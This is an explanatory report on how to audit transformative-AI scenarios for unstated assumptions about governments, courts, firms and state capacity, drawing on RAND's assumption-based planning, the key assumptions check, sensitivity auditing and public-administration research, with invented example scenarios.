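# Auditing transformative AI scenarios for hidden assumptions about institutions

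## What a scenario audit examines

A scenario is a connected account of how the future could unfold, either as a sequence of events or as one combination of conditions. Military planners, oil companies and climate scientists have written scenarios for decades. More recently, people who study artificial intelligence have begun writing them too, mostly about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In these accounts, governments pass laws, regulators inspect laboratories, firms comply or cheat, and rival states sign treaties or refuse to. Writers often explain the technology at length but barely explain why these institutions act as they do. A scenario audit is a close reading of such an account. The auditor identifies what governments, courts, firms and treaties must do for the story to work, and which parts of the conclusion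 would no longer hold if they did something else.

### Scenarios, forecasts and formal models

The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a believable account of one possible future, built on assumptions that fit together and do not contradict one another. It adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts, but many practitioners use the word for predictive work too. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, includes predictive work for that reason, though it notes that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two early scenario writers, would have objected. The broader usage is more practical here because one of the best-known AI scenarios is an attempt at prediction.

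Unlike a scenario, a probability forecast attaches a number to a question that someone can later settle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects the main forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the community's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most kinds of work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although the site's criteria are less demanding than many definitions of AGI.

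Such numbers give very little information about how the predicted outcome would come about. The same 2023 survey also asked when all human labour would be fully automated, and the median answer was 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how the question was framed, and point out that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. The 69 years therefore include some allowance for employers, customers, unions and law, but nobody can tell from the number what the respondents assumed about any of them.

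A formal model at least makes its assumptions visible, because the modeller writes relationships as equations and picks values for the inputs. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff", for instance, uses the rate at which AI can replace human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency to produce a distribution for the time between human-level and far superhuman systems. Sarma and colleagues regard the explicit assumptions, more than any date the model produces, as its main contribution. Assumptions about institutions can be made explicit in the same way. The economic model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) starts by assuming that human-owned companies administer the proceeds of AI services. The paper then allows that AI systems might one day administer the proceeds themselves, and represents this with a variable that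 approaches 1 as they take over. A reader who doubts that human ownership will last knows which variable to change. In a story, the same assumption might appear only in half a sentence about a company paying its shareholders, or not at all.

### Kinds of scenario

A predictive scenario is its authors' best guess at what will happen. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) give "predictive accuracy" as their goal in *AI 2027*. A prescriptive scenario shows what would follow if people took recommended actions. For example, *AI 2040*, also from the AI Futures Project, recommends an international deal that delays superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040.

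Prescriptive scenarios need some care because they combine recommendations with forecasts. The AI Futures Project does not expect governments to adopt its plan, but it does predict what would happen if they did. A scenario can recommend that governments sign a treaty, and the recommendation is not wrong just because no government has followed it yet. The claim that firms would then comply with the treaty is a forecast, which an auditor can question like any other.

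*AI 2027* is also a single storyline, though it forks near the end into two outcomes. The alternative is a set of contrasting futures. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, presents five and assigns no likelihoods to them. Sets like this are usually written to explore what can happen, whereas predictive scenarios are written to forecast what will happen and prescriptive ones to work out how to reach a target.

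Sets of scenarios often begin as grids. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI governance, gives a small example with two uncertainties. One is when AGI arrives, with the values business as usual, about 20 years and about 5 years. The other is how hard it is to make AI systems safe, with the values optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. Combining them gives nine scenarios. The uncertainties should be examined jointly because the answers interact. For example, someone might generally prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years but prefer 5 years if safety turns out to be easy.

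That grid does not include governments. Institutions can be added, but the number of scenarios then grows fast. A study by Kilian and colleagues that Convergence Analysis describes has 14 parameters, including international governance and the degree of coordination between companies. These parameters combine into 15,116,544 scenarios, which the researchers reduced to four using expert forecasts and a computer.

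Where an auditor should look depends on whether the work presents a single storyline or a set of scenarios. A single storyline can specify the month an order goes out and the office that issues it, so it makes many specific assumptions about institutions. In a set, many of these assumptions are hidden in the decision about which combinations of conditions to exclude. For example, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, excluded a US–China arms race without AI-automated research.

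### Four kinds of claim about an institution

In this report, an institution is a lasting set of rules together with the organisations that make, apply or follow them. Regulators, courts, markets and treaties all count. Economists and political scientists often use a broader definition. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, defines institutions as systems of established social rules that structure social interactions, which includes language, money and table manners as well as law and firms. According to *Formal and informal institutions*, there is now a near-consensus on something like that definition.

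It is harder to explain why people follow the rules. Some theorists define an institution as a rule, and others define it as an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning as long as everyone else keeps to it. Hindriks and Guala (2015) argue in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria* that neither view is adequate alone, and they try to combine them. Scenario writers tend to include the rule and leave out the equilibrium. They describe a law passing and then assume that everyone obeys it, without explaining why.

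If a story includes a regulator that inspects AI laboratories, the writer might be making four claims, which it helps to separate. The first is that the regulator wants to inspect them, which is a claim about its aims and about the politicians who appoint its head. The second is that the law allows it to. The third is that it has the staff, money, skill and access to the building that it needs. The fourth is about what other people believe, namely that the laboratories expect an inspection. This can matter even if no inspector ever arrives, because a firm that expects a visit may well tidy up beforehand.

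Legal rules often differ from working rules, the ones people actually follow. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* sorts the relation between them into three types: the two roughly coincide, the legal rules match practice only once social norms have supplemented or amended them, or the legal rules bear no evident relation to practice. Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, adds that people break, reinterpret and rewrite rules, so even an accurate account of what the law permits at the start of a scenario may be out of date by the end.

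Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* provides a checklist for auditing scenario sentences. In their scheme, a complete rule specifies who it applies to, what they must, may or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. A typical scenario sentence gives only an actor and an act. The reader fills in whether the act is required, allowed or forbidden, the conditions and the consequences without noticing.

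### Hidden assumptions

A hidden assumption is a claim that a scenario needs to reach its conclusion but that its authors do not state. Most facts that a scenario leaves out are not hidden assumptions, because they make no difference to how it ends.

An assumption stated openly is not hidden, even if it is doubtful, because readers can see where they might disagree. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that their analysis largely takes for granted that current investment and progress will continue, and they list things that could stop them, including tighter credit, a public backlash and regulatory intervention.

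A simplification made for the story is not a hidden assumption either. Kokotajlo and colleagues invent a leading company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, and renaming it would change nothing else. They also imagine its competitors three to nine months behind. That lead is an assumption, because its size limits how long the company can stop before they catch up, but it is an open one, since the scenario states it.

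Third, an audit sets aside mistakes of fact. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* noticed a footnote in which world GDP grows by "200x orders of magnitude" in the 2030s. Taken literally, that means multiplying GDP by a one followed by 200 zeros. The footnote also puts the rise in average wealth at about 200 times, so the intended figure was evidently 200-fold growth. Correcting an error like this doesn't change whether the argument holds.

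The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* identifies a good candidate for a hidden assumption in the strict sense. It argues that the plan details how to make computing power visible to governments but includes no actual decision procedures. If that is right, the scenario depends on the parties reaching decisions but never explains how they would.

### One sentence and what it needs

An invented scenario might include the line "In March the government halts the training run." A training run is the long computation a developer uses to produce a new AI model. The line describes the halt as a single event and leaves out what has to be true for it to happen and to do any good. The table lists those conditions.

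| What must be true | Kind of claim | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in government knows of the run | What the government is able to do | Nobody issues an order |
| Someone has legal authority to stop it | What the government is allowed to do | The order is only a request |
| An order goes out in time | What officials want, and how fast they are able to act | The firm finishes the model first |
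| The firm obeys | What the firm wants, and what it expects to happen if it refuses | The run continues, perhaps somewhere else |
| No court suspends the order | What the law allows, as judges read it | The run resumes |
| Rivals do not overtake | What other firms and states want and are able to do | The halt works, and the same danger appears elsewhere |

The last row differs from the others because its sentence is still true if a government halts a run and a competitor overtakes it. But an author normally includes a halt for a purpose, such as allowing six months of safety research before anyone builds a more dangerous system, and that purpose requires rivals to stay behind.

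Timing deserves closer scrutiny than it usually gets. Suppose a scenario includes a training run that lasts 100 days. Officials learn of it on day 60 and their lawyers need three weeks, so the order to halt it goes out on day 81, 19 days before the run ends. If the officials had learned of the run three weeks later, the firm would already have had its model when the order arrived, and any later events that depend on the halt would lose their basis.

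Writing the conditions down helps because a reader who finds each step very likely may accept the sentence without noticing that all the steps together are only slightly more likely than not. If each condition in the table has a 90 percent chance of holding, given that those above it hold, the chance that the first five all hold is about 59 percent. With the sixth, it is about 53 percent. For the chance of all six to reach 90 percent, each would need a chance above 98 percent. These figures are made up, and they cover only this one route, since the firm might also stop of its own accord or run out of money.

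A scenario in which no government intervenes implies, even without stating it, that governments did not know, did not care, had no power or were too slow. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how narratives about AI shape policy, offers questions for reading such texts, including whether a text presents AI's development as inevitable or leaves room for human agency. Where it looks inevitable, an auditor should ask which institutions had to stay passive, and why they would.

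### What the auditor can report

An audit produces a ranked list of assumptions, each with the conclusions that depend on it. The ranking depends on how the scenario ends. If the story with the March halt ends in safety because the pause gained six months, the assumption about rivals belongs near the top. If it ends in a constitutional crisis over the order, the assumption about the court ranks higher and the one about rivals hardly matters. An auditor who ranks assumptions without first identifying the conclusion will therefore rank them badly.

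An audit cannot determine whether a scenario will happen. A failed assumption rules out one path to an outcome, but there may be others. A scenario that passes the audit may still be unlikely, because a series of individually reasonable steps can be improbable as a whole. A track record of resolved forecasts would help turn judgements of plausibility into probabilities, but Sarma and colleagues list resolved forecasts among the things that AGI forecasting lacks. Two readers who agree on every item in the audit's list can still assign the scenario very different probabilities.

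## Finding the assumptions a conclusion depends on

Before ranking a scenario's assumptions, an auditor has to find them, including those the author never wrote down. The most fully developed procedure for this comes from military planning. In 1987, James Dewar and Morlie Levin at RAND began working on a long-range planning problem for the US Army, whose planners had been extending current trends up to 30 years ahead. Two years later the Berlin Wall fell, and the trends became much less useful. Dewar writes in his 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* that this event started a long conversation with the Army about how to plan in uncertain times.

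### Assumption-based planning

Planners who use the method start from an existing plan. Dewar (2002) says in *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool* that the method is no use for planning from scratch.

*Assumption-Based Planning*, a 1993 RAND report by Dewar, Builder and colleagues, defines an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" that an organisation's current operations or plans depend on. In *A taxonomy of assumptions*, a chapter of the 2002 book also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar replaced "assertion" with "judgment or evaluation". Neither definition mentions whether the assumption is true. The 1993 report leaves this out on purpose, so that planners also list the claims they regard as facts.

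An assumption is load-bearing (the 1993 report says "important") if "its negation would lead to significant changes" in those operations or plans. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "important". For example, the Army had spent a lot of money preparing to fight alongside other countries' forces, but its assumption that it would do so was not load-bearing, because it would have operated the same way alone.

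An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event, even an unlikely one, could make it false within the planning horizon, which is the latest date the planners consider. Without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable. For example, the Army once assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. European governments could have asked the troops to leave, or American voters could have turned against the deployment. The assumption actually failed because the Soviet threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues admit planners would not have picked as the most plausible cause.

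The method has five steps. Planners identify the plan's assumptions and then pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. They set signposts for each of these. A signpost is a development, or a level that some measure reaches, which shows that an assumption has become more or less likely to fail. Planners also plan shaping actions to keep the assumption true (or to make it fail, if they prefer that) and hedging actions to prepare the organisation in case it fails anyway.

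RAND tried the method on AirLand Battle-Future, a draft concept for how the Army would fight. The researchers compiled 23 assumptions from the documents and from interviews with the drafters, who had left eight of them unstated. The 1993 report gives nine of the 23 as examples, and the researchers thought that only the unstated ones among these nine were arguably load-bearing. One of the unstated assumptions was that American long-range weapons would be effective. The researchers judged it vulnerable because other countries might develop countermeasures within 30 years. The signposts were demonstrations and deployments of countermeasures, and the main shaping action was to spend enough on research to keep the weapons effective.

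The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell is the report's clearest example of hedging. In the early 1980s it was considering a very expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic, which would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners imagined that the Soviet Union might open up to the West and sell Europe cheap gas. They could not prevent that, so they worked on making the platform cheaper and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, Shell could buy reserves for half their price six months earlier.

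### Looking for what nobody wrote down

Dewar's simplest technique for finding unstated assumptions is a word search. *Assumption-Based Planning by James A. Dewar* (2026), an online summary of his book, recommends marking every "will" and every "must" in a plan. "Competition will be brutal" is a prediction phrased as a fact, and a "must" shows where the planners think they have no choice. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for the sentences that record a choice. If an army plans to stress offensive operations, a reader can ask what kind of world would make that a good idea. The reader learns very little from a plan to produce soldiers of the highest quality, since hardly any army would plan to produce bad ones.

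Planners can also connect each action to a belief about the future that would justify it. A company planning an expensive factory may believe that demand will rise. If none of its stated beliefs explains the factory, it probably has an unstated one, perhaps that spare capacity will deter competitors. Leed, Isaacson and Dewar (1997) added this as a separate step when RAND examined Force XXI, the Army's plan for the next century, because that plan was still incomplete.

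A third technique is a thought experiment. Participants in the Army study imagined that they had slept for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to work out what the Army now did and how it fought. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, such as whether the Army had taken on more domestic missions, but no question could depend on the answer to another. With so few questions, people ask about what matters most. Sixteen people started the exercise and 14 completed all three rounds. The researchers then matched the changes people had asked about with the assumptions on their list, but they concede that they had no systematic procedure for this.

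In *The essence of Assumption-Based Planning*, the opening chapter of the 2002 book, Dewar also suggests showing fresh readers the list of load-bearing assumptions and telling them that it is all the planners could think of. These readers tend to add something that seems obvious to them, which reveals some of the most critical unstated assumptions.

An auditor needs a standard of proof for claiming that an author has assumed something, because such claims are easy to make. Dewar and colleagues use a "weight-of-evidence" argument, in which the auditor shows where the plan relies on the assumption, explains what would go wrong with the plan if the assumption were false, and points out that the planners never discuss what they would do in that case. An auditor who can't do all three may be reading the assumption into the text.

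However good the techniques, an auditor's list of assumptions has no natural end. Delin, Chittleborough and Delin (1994) suggest why in *What is an Assumption?*, where they argue that an assumption is a constraint on how someone thinks, and that the sentence expressing it is a separate thing, which they call a postulate. If they are right, a scenario's writer has no finished list in mind for an auditor to copy, so the auditor has to write the sentences and can always write more.

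Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can never know whether they have found every assumption. They say only that 2,000 would clearly be too many, and they expect repeated planning cycles to catch what earlier ones missed. This works better for an army than for the reader of a scenario, because a scenario often appears only once. It may be optimistic even for plans. Iley and Bil, in *Towards a Proposed Process to Manage Assumptions during the In-Service Phase* (2015), compared several planning methods and criticised Dewar's for having no continuous review once planning is over. An auditor therefore needs a rule for when to stop, and a workable one is to stop once several new readers in a row have added no assumption that would change the ending. This limits the work but doesn't prove that the list is complete.

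### From a plan to a scenario

In a scenario, an assumption is load-bearing if its failure would change the conclusion. The planning horizon becomes the period the scenario covers, and signposts are used the same way as in a plan. A scenario, unlike a plan, may have no owner who can act on it, so shaping and hedging actions apply only when the reader can take them, as a minister or the head of an AI company could.

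The range of assumptions also grows. RAND's researchers focused mainly on features of the world that the Army could not control, since the Army could decide the rest for itself. In a predictive scenario, the behaviour of every institution is an assumption, including that of the author's own government. In a prescriptive scenario, all of this behaviour is an assumption except the recommended actions.

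The search techniques also need adjusting, because an auditor is looking for events without a cause rather than a planner's actions without a reason. Scenario writers often use the present or past tense, so a search for "will" may find very little. It works better to mark every sentence in which an institution does something and ask why it would. The sleeper's questions need only a small change. Someone who slept through the whole story may ask ten yes-or-no questions about what governments, courts and companies did, and then has to guess how it ended.

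An auditor tests whether a scenario's conclusion depends on an assumption by negating the assumption, retelling the story and checking whether the story still ends the same way.

The literal negation of an assumption is often too weak to be interesting. If a scenario assumes that a law passes in April, the literal negation is true even if the law passes in May. *Assumption Surfacing*, a short guide to a related technique, recommends writing a counter-assumption, which need not be the exact negation, and deleting the pair if it would make little difference which of the two was true. For a scenario, it also helps to ask how badly the assumption has to fail before the ending changes.

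The retelling also needs limits, because an inventive auditor can make a scenario end in any way they like. A sensible rule is to add no lucky or unlucky events that weren't in the original. The characters keep the aims and resources the author gave them and respond to the change as people in their position plausibly would.

### The test on a six-sentence story

Here is an invented scenario:

> In January 2029 the largest AI company tells its national regulator that its new model could build a superintelligent successor within twelve months. The regulator's engineers test the model and confirm the claim in February. At the start of April the legislature bans the largest training runs until January 2031. The company sues but stops work on the successor. By June, the two other countries with equally advanced companies have passed the same ban. In January 2031 safety researchers work out how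 to control such a system, and the first superintelligence, completed that autumn, obeys its operators.

The scenario concludes that the first superintelligence obeys its operators. If the safety research takes until January 2031 in every version of the scenario, this conclusion holds as long as nobody completes a superintelligence before then.

If the company doesn't report its model's capabilities in January 2029, nobody else in the story knows about them. The company then finishes the successor in January 2030, a year too early for the story's ending to happen. The ending therefore depends on the company reporting, which it might not do, since the story mentions no legal duty to report and the company has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

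The ending requires only that the legislature act before January 2030. In the scenario it acts within three months, which is fast, but a ban in November 2029 would have been early enough. An auditor who recorded "the legislature acts within three months" as the assumption the ending depends on would make the scenario look more fragile than it is.

The author doesn't say what the courts do, so the ending depends on a hidden assumption about them. When the ban starts, the company has done three months of work on the successor and has nine left. If a court suspended the ban at the start of September 2029, the company would finish at the start of June 2030, seven months before the safety research is done. If the court waited until June 2030, the company would finish in March 2031 and the ending would still hold. The ending therefore requires only that the courts leave the ban in place for a year,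 until April 2030, even if the government later loses the case.

The conclusion probably doesn't depend on the regulator's test of the model. If the regulator's engineers can't confirm the danger, the legislature still has the company's word for it, and the company has little reason to invent a danger that could get its work banned. Someone who thinks AI companies exaggerate to impress investors would instead have the legislature wait for proof. In that version, the company finishes in January 2030, and the conclusion does depend on the regulator's skill. Comparing the two versions doesn't settle the disagreement, but it shows the two readers exactly what they disagree about.

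| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Load-bearing** | The company reports what its model can do. The legislature acts before January 2030. The company obeys the ban. The courts leave the ban in place until April 2030. Both other countries ban such runs in time, and their companies obey. | Companies remain subject to the law of the country they operate in. |
| **Not load-bearing** | The regulator's engineers can confirm the company's claim. | Some public office is able to receive the company's report. |

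An auditor should spend most of their time on the top left cell. They should also recheck the top right cell, because assumptions end up there when nobody can imagine them failing.

### What auditors of models add

Sensitivity analysis, in which modellers change a model's inputs and see how much the result changes, is a numerical version of the negation test. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) argue in *What do I make of your latinorum?* that this is not enough when a model informs policy. Modellers choose which inputs to vary, and they don't vary assumptions they have unknowingly built into the model's structure.

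Saltelli and colleagues propose a broader review called sensitivity auditing, which has seven rules. One rule is to practise "assumption hunting", which means looking for whatever the modellers took for granted without saying so. Another is to find the sensitive assumptions before a critic exposes them in public. Saltelli and colleagues also warn against using mathematics rhetorically. Precise dates in a scenario can have the same rhetorical effect. A reader may trust a story more because a law passes on 3 April, even if the author had no particular reason for choosing that day.

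Saltelli and colleagues also want analysts to explore the whole space of assumptions, and the six-sentence story shows why. Suppose the legislature passes the ban at the start of November 2029, and a court suspends it at the start of June 2030. Either change alone leaves the ending the same. If both happen, the company has done ten months of work when the ban starts and has two left. It does the remaining work after the suspension and finishes at the start of August 2030, five months before the safety research is done. An auditor who negates one assumption at a time would miss this combination. Checking pairs is manageable for a short list, but longer lists need a computer, as in scenario discovery.

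In *A method for the analysis of assumptions in model-based environmental assessments*, Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen (2011) also consider the analyst's own values. Their procedure is to list the assumptions in a calculation, from its inputs to its result. A group then selects those that probably influence the result most. For each one, the group considers how plausible it is, whether the analyst had alternatives, whether a shortage of time or data forced the choice, and whether colleagues and affected people would have chosen the same. The group also considers how far the choice might reflect the analyst's own views and interests. An assumption that does badly on these criteria and strongly influences the result is a weak link. The analyst can then try an alternative, and should in any case tell readers about the weak assumption.

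The same questions are useful for the six-sentence story. Its author could have had the legislature reject the ban, weaken it or argue about it until 2031. Someone who wants such a ban is more likely to write that it passes in April, and someone who opposes it might write about how companies evade it. Neither version is wrong for that reason, but readers can learn something from the choice about the author as well as about legislatures.

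Auditors have values too, and they can easily miss an assumption they share with the author. The Army study had this problem because everyone in the sleeper exercise worked at RAND, although almost half were serving officers on assignment there. Dewar and colleagues say that knowledge of the organisation is crucial for identifying its assumptions, but that outsiders may be better at thinking of ways those assumptions could fail. An AI scenario would therefore benefit from readers such as a judge, a civil servant who has tried to hire engineers, and someone who knows how the Chinese government makes decisions. Premortems, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why, can also help, but only if the participants don't all think alike.

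Comparing several scenarios may not expose a hidden assumption, because an assumption can appear in all of them simply because nobody thought of changing it. Policy Horizons Canada's *Module 2*, part of a government training manual on foresight, recommends relying on assumptions that have proved robust across a range of futures. This is good advice if the scenario writers tried to make those assumptions fail.

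### The key assumptions check, and whether such methods work

Intelligence analysts have a simpler procedure called the key assumptions check. According to *Key Assumptions Check*, a guide that draws on a 2015 textbook by Beebe and Pherson, a group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions behind an analysis and criticises them. The group then sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported, and refines the list.

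The check is quick, and it makes people state their evidence. But its three categories don't show how much each assumption matters. In the six-sentence story, the assumption that the regulator can test the model might be unsupported, but the ending would probably survive without it. The categories can also mislead because an assumption that is well supported today could still fail. In 1985, analysts would have had excellent evidence that the Army would keep large forces in Europe. A grid that plots importance against certainty is better for auditing a scenario. *Key Assumptions Check / Assumption Mapping* compares the two methods and traces the grid to work by Mason and Mitroff in 1981.

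Language models can list some of the assumptions. *Key Assumptions Check*, a separate set of notes on the technique, describes how Scott Roberts used one in 2025 to check a finished report on North Korean IT workers. The model found about 30 assumptions of "varying quality". It often missed evidence elsewhere in the report because Roberts had to feed it the text in pieces. A model that can read the whole report at once should avoid that mistake, though it may still share some of the author's assumptions.

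There is little controlled evidence that any of these methods improves judgment. RAND reviewed such methods for the US intelligence agencies in 2016, and a summary of *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* reports that most have a sensible logical design but few have empirical support. The review also notes that earlier experiments tested individuals, whereas analysts normally use the techniques in groups.

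The experiments had mixed results. In Folker (2000), military analysts trained in a structured way of comparing hypotheses did better than analysts who worked as usual. Cheikes and colleagues (2004) gave participants 60 pieces of evidence about an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Some used the analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several explanations. The technique reduced their tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence analysis. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the same technique or not. They found mixed evidence that it reduced this bias, and signs that it might make judgments less consistent and less accurate. The analysts trained in the technique did not follow all of its steps.

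None of these three experiments tested a key assumptions check or assumption-based planning, so they provide little evidence about whether listing assumptions helps. They do show that a sensible-looking method can fail to help experienced people.

The evidence for assumption-based planning comes mostly from its developers. Dewar and colleagues wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method effective, and proposed judging theirs by whether planners found it useful. That is a weak test, since planners can like a method that doesn't help them. Dewar's later book adds some cases. In one, from late 2000, the method showed that a manufacturer's plans depended on continued economic growth, which surprised its head of planning. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn, so the company was less surprised than it might have been but still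 not well prepared. Dewar reports that a typical application finds one or two unstated assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. If so, the method helps planners find assumptions they had overlooked, but nobody has shown that it leads them to make better decisions.

The RAND review suggests ways to find out more, including experiments with groups and case studies of questions whose answers later become known. A first experiment on scenarios could be quite cheap. Researchers could write several short stories with known hidden assumptions, give them to two sets of readers, and teach only one set the negation test. They could then count how many of these assumptions each set finds, and how many assumptions it wrongly reports as necessary to the ending.

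## State capacity: what governments are assumed able to do

In the six-sentence story, the legislature bans the largest training runs and the company stops. No official has to hire anyone, visit a data centre or work out which runs are large enough to count. A government that can pass a ban may not be able to apply it. Political scientists call the ability to apply it "state capacity", which here means a government's ability to carry out a particular task it has decided on.

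### Capacity, will, law and regime

The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out political decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example of despotic power is a Red Queen who can have anyone within reach beheaded on a whim. A modern democracy can't do that, but it can tax people's incomes at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

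Combining despotic and infrastructural power gives four types of state. Feudal states had little of either, empires such as Rome had mainly despotic power, modern democracies have mainly infrastructural power, and authoritarian states have both. But Mann thinks that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some infrastructural reach in exchange for their despotic power, and that neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. A scenario in which an authoritarian government carries out an AI policy faster than a democracy therefore needs a reason beyond the type of regime, because such a government may decide faster but still needs people who can do the work.

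Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, base their definition of state capacity on infrastructural power and treat despotic power as a subject for the study of regimes. They warn against judging capacity by results, because a state that doesn't do something may have chosen not to. Legal authority is separate from both capacity and will. For example, an agency can employ many engineers but have no legal right to enter a laboratory.

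For Hanson and Sigman, a capable state can defend itself, keep order, provide the basic infrastructure an economy needs and collect revenue. They distinguish extractive capacity (raising revenue), coercive capacity (keeping order and enforcing compliance) and administrative capacity (making policy, delivering services and regulating business). To measure these, they combined 21 indicators from 1960 to 2015, covering up to 163 countries in a year. Some indicators are indirect. For example, they treat a high share of income tax in government revenue as a sign of administrative capacity, because income tax requires better records than customs duties do.

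They then tested whether the data contained one, two or three dimensions. Only the one-dimensional model gave consistent results, so their index is a single number for each country and year. They conclude that the three capacities are distinct in theory but support one another in practice. The index is of limited use for auditing an AI scenario because it ends in 2015 and none of its indicators measures whether officials can examine an AI system.

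### Strong at one task, weak at another

A state can be capable at some tasks and poor at others, which a single score per country might hide. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) point out in *Building State Capability* that India put a satellite into orbit around Mars in 2014 while performing very poorly at policing, basic education and health. They also cite a survey in which over 1,000 Bolivian officials rated other public agencies. The ombudsman and the electoral court scored above 80 for service, and the police in Santa Cruz scored below 30.

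These findings are compatible with a one-dimensional index of state capacity, since countries that are good at collecting taxes may well tend to be good at keeping order too. But scenarios usually depend on one agency doing one job, and a national average gives little information about that.

Andrews and colleagues start with the question "capability to do what?" and sort tasks by whether they need many people, whether those people must use judgement about facts that outsiders can't easily check, whether the work provides a service or imposes an obligation, and whether an established method exists. Building schools takes many people, but they can follow a fairly standard process. Regulators have to use judgement, and the firms they regulate may resist, mislead or bribe them. A government can therefore be good at building infrastructure and bad at inspecting it. An inspector may falsely report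 that a factory is clean, which may suit the factory's owner, and outsiders can't check that report as easily as they can see whether a school has been built.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Nearly all the reports put emissions just below the legal limit, but many factories emitted two or three times as much as reported, and others emitted much less. Andrews and colleagues suggest that auditors had no reason to spend money on a visit when they could write down a number that would attract no attention. A scenario in which AI companies hire their own safety auditors should include a reason to expect those auditors to report accurately.

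Hiring experts doesn't by itself ensure that a government agency performs well. In a study in rural Madhya Pradesh, people trained to pose as patients visited the same qualified doctors in two settings. Checklist completion was below 3 percent in the doctors' public clinics and 27 percent in their private practices. If a scenario gives a regulator 100 skilled engineers, readers still can't tell what the agency will do with their skills.

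The table applies the four questions to tasks that a scenario might give a government.

| Task | People needed | Judgement needed | Who would resist | Established method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every adult a monthly sum | Many | Little | Hardly anyone | Yes |
| Order a known company to withdraw a product | Few | Little, once someone has decided | The company | Yes |
| Test a new model for dangerous abilities | Few | A lot | The company, if a bad result delays the release | Only in part |
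| Search data centres for unreported training runs | Many, if there are many sites | A lot | Anyone hiding a run | Only in part |

A few dozen excellent people might be able to test the models of a handful of companies. Andrews and colleagues note that many countries have impressive central banks or top courts even where the rest of the government works badly, partly because the members of a small elite body care what their peers think. They caution that this success doesn't show the same government could manage a task that requires a large workforce. An international deal like the one in *AI 2040* would need both the work of small expert bodies and tasks that require a large workforce.

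### Questions for any government action

When a government acts in a scenario, an auditor should ask which body acts, under what law, with what staff and budget, how fast, and when it last did something similar.

A scenario should name the body that acts rather than "the government", because a trade ministry, an intelligence service and a standards institute have different powers and staff. The auditor also looks for an existing statute that someone could use, even one written for another purpose. If there is none, the scenario has to leave time to pass one.

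An auditor can often check staffing assumptions with simple arithmetic. Suppose a government in a scenario creates a regulator in April that inspects 40 data centres every month from June. If each inspection takes four people ten working days, including the report, the regulator needs 1,600 working days a month. At 20 working days per person, that is 80 inspectors, without counting managers, holidays or training. If the regulator can hire ten inspectors a month, it has 20 by June and can inspect ten data centres a month, a quarter of the planned number. It reaches full strength in December. The auditor can then use the negation test to check whether the scenario's ending would still happen after six months of partial inspection.

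Official timetables are a poor guide to how fast governments act. Andrews and colleagues compare how long a construction permit should take under the law with how long firms say it took. Firms that obtained a permit reported an average of 47 days in countries where the legal process takes more than 300 days, and 58 days in countries where it takes fewer than 200. Differences between firms within a country were much larger. Where the legal process takes 200 to 300 days, quick firms reported 15 days and slow ones 165. An auditor should therefore look at how long the agency has actually taken, and for what kinds of firms.

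A precedent is useful only if it involved a similar task. A medicines regulator's record of recalling drugs is some evidence that a government could order a company to withdraw an AI model, but little evidence that the government could find a model the company had hidden.

### Seventy agreements

A programme can have money, legal authority and goodwill and still fail because too many people have to agree. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky argued this in their 1973 book *Implementation*, a study of a federal project in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration funded an aircraft hangar and a terminal, meant to create permanent jobs for minority workers. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, the money was available, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened, for reasons Pressman and Wildavsky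 found "prosaic and everyday".

Contemporary Thinkers' short guide to *Implementation* summarises the book's general argument. Every programme has decision points where somebody must give clearance, and the chance of success falls sharply as the number of clearances grows. If a programme needs 70 clearances and each has an independent 90 percent chance, the chance of getting them all is about 0.06 percent (0.9^70). The chance falls below half at the seventh clearance. Even if each clearance has a 99 percent chance, the chance of getting all 70 is only about 50 percent.

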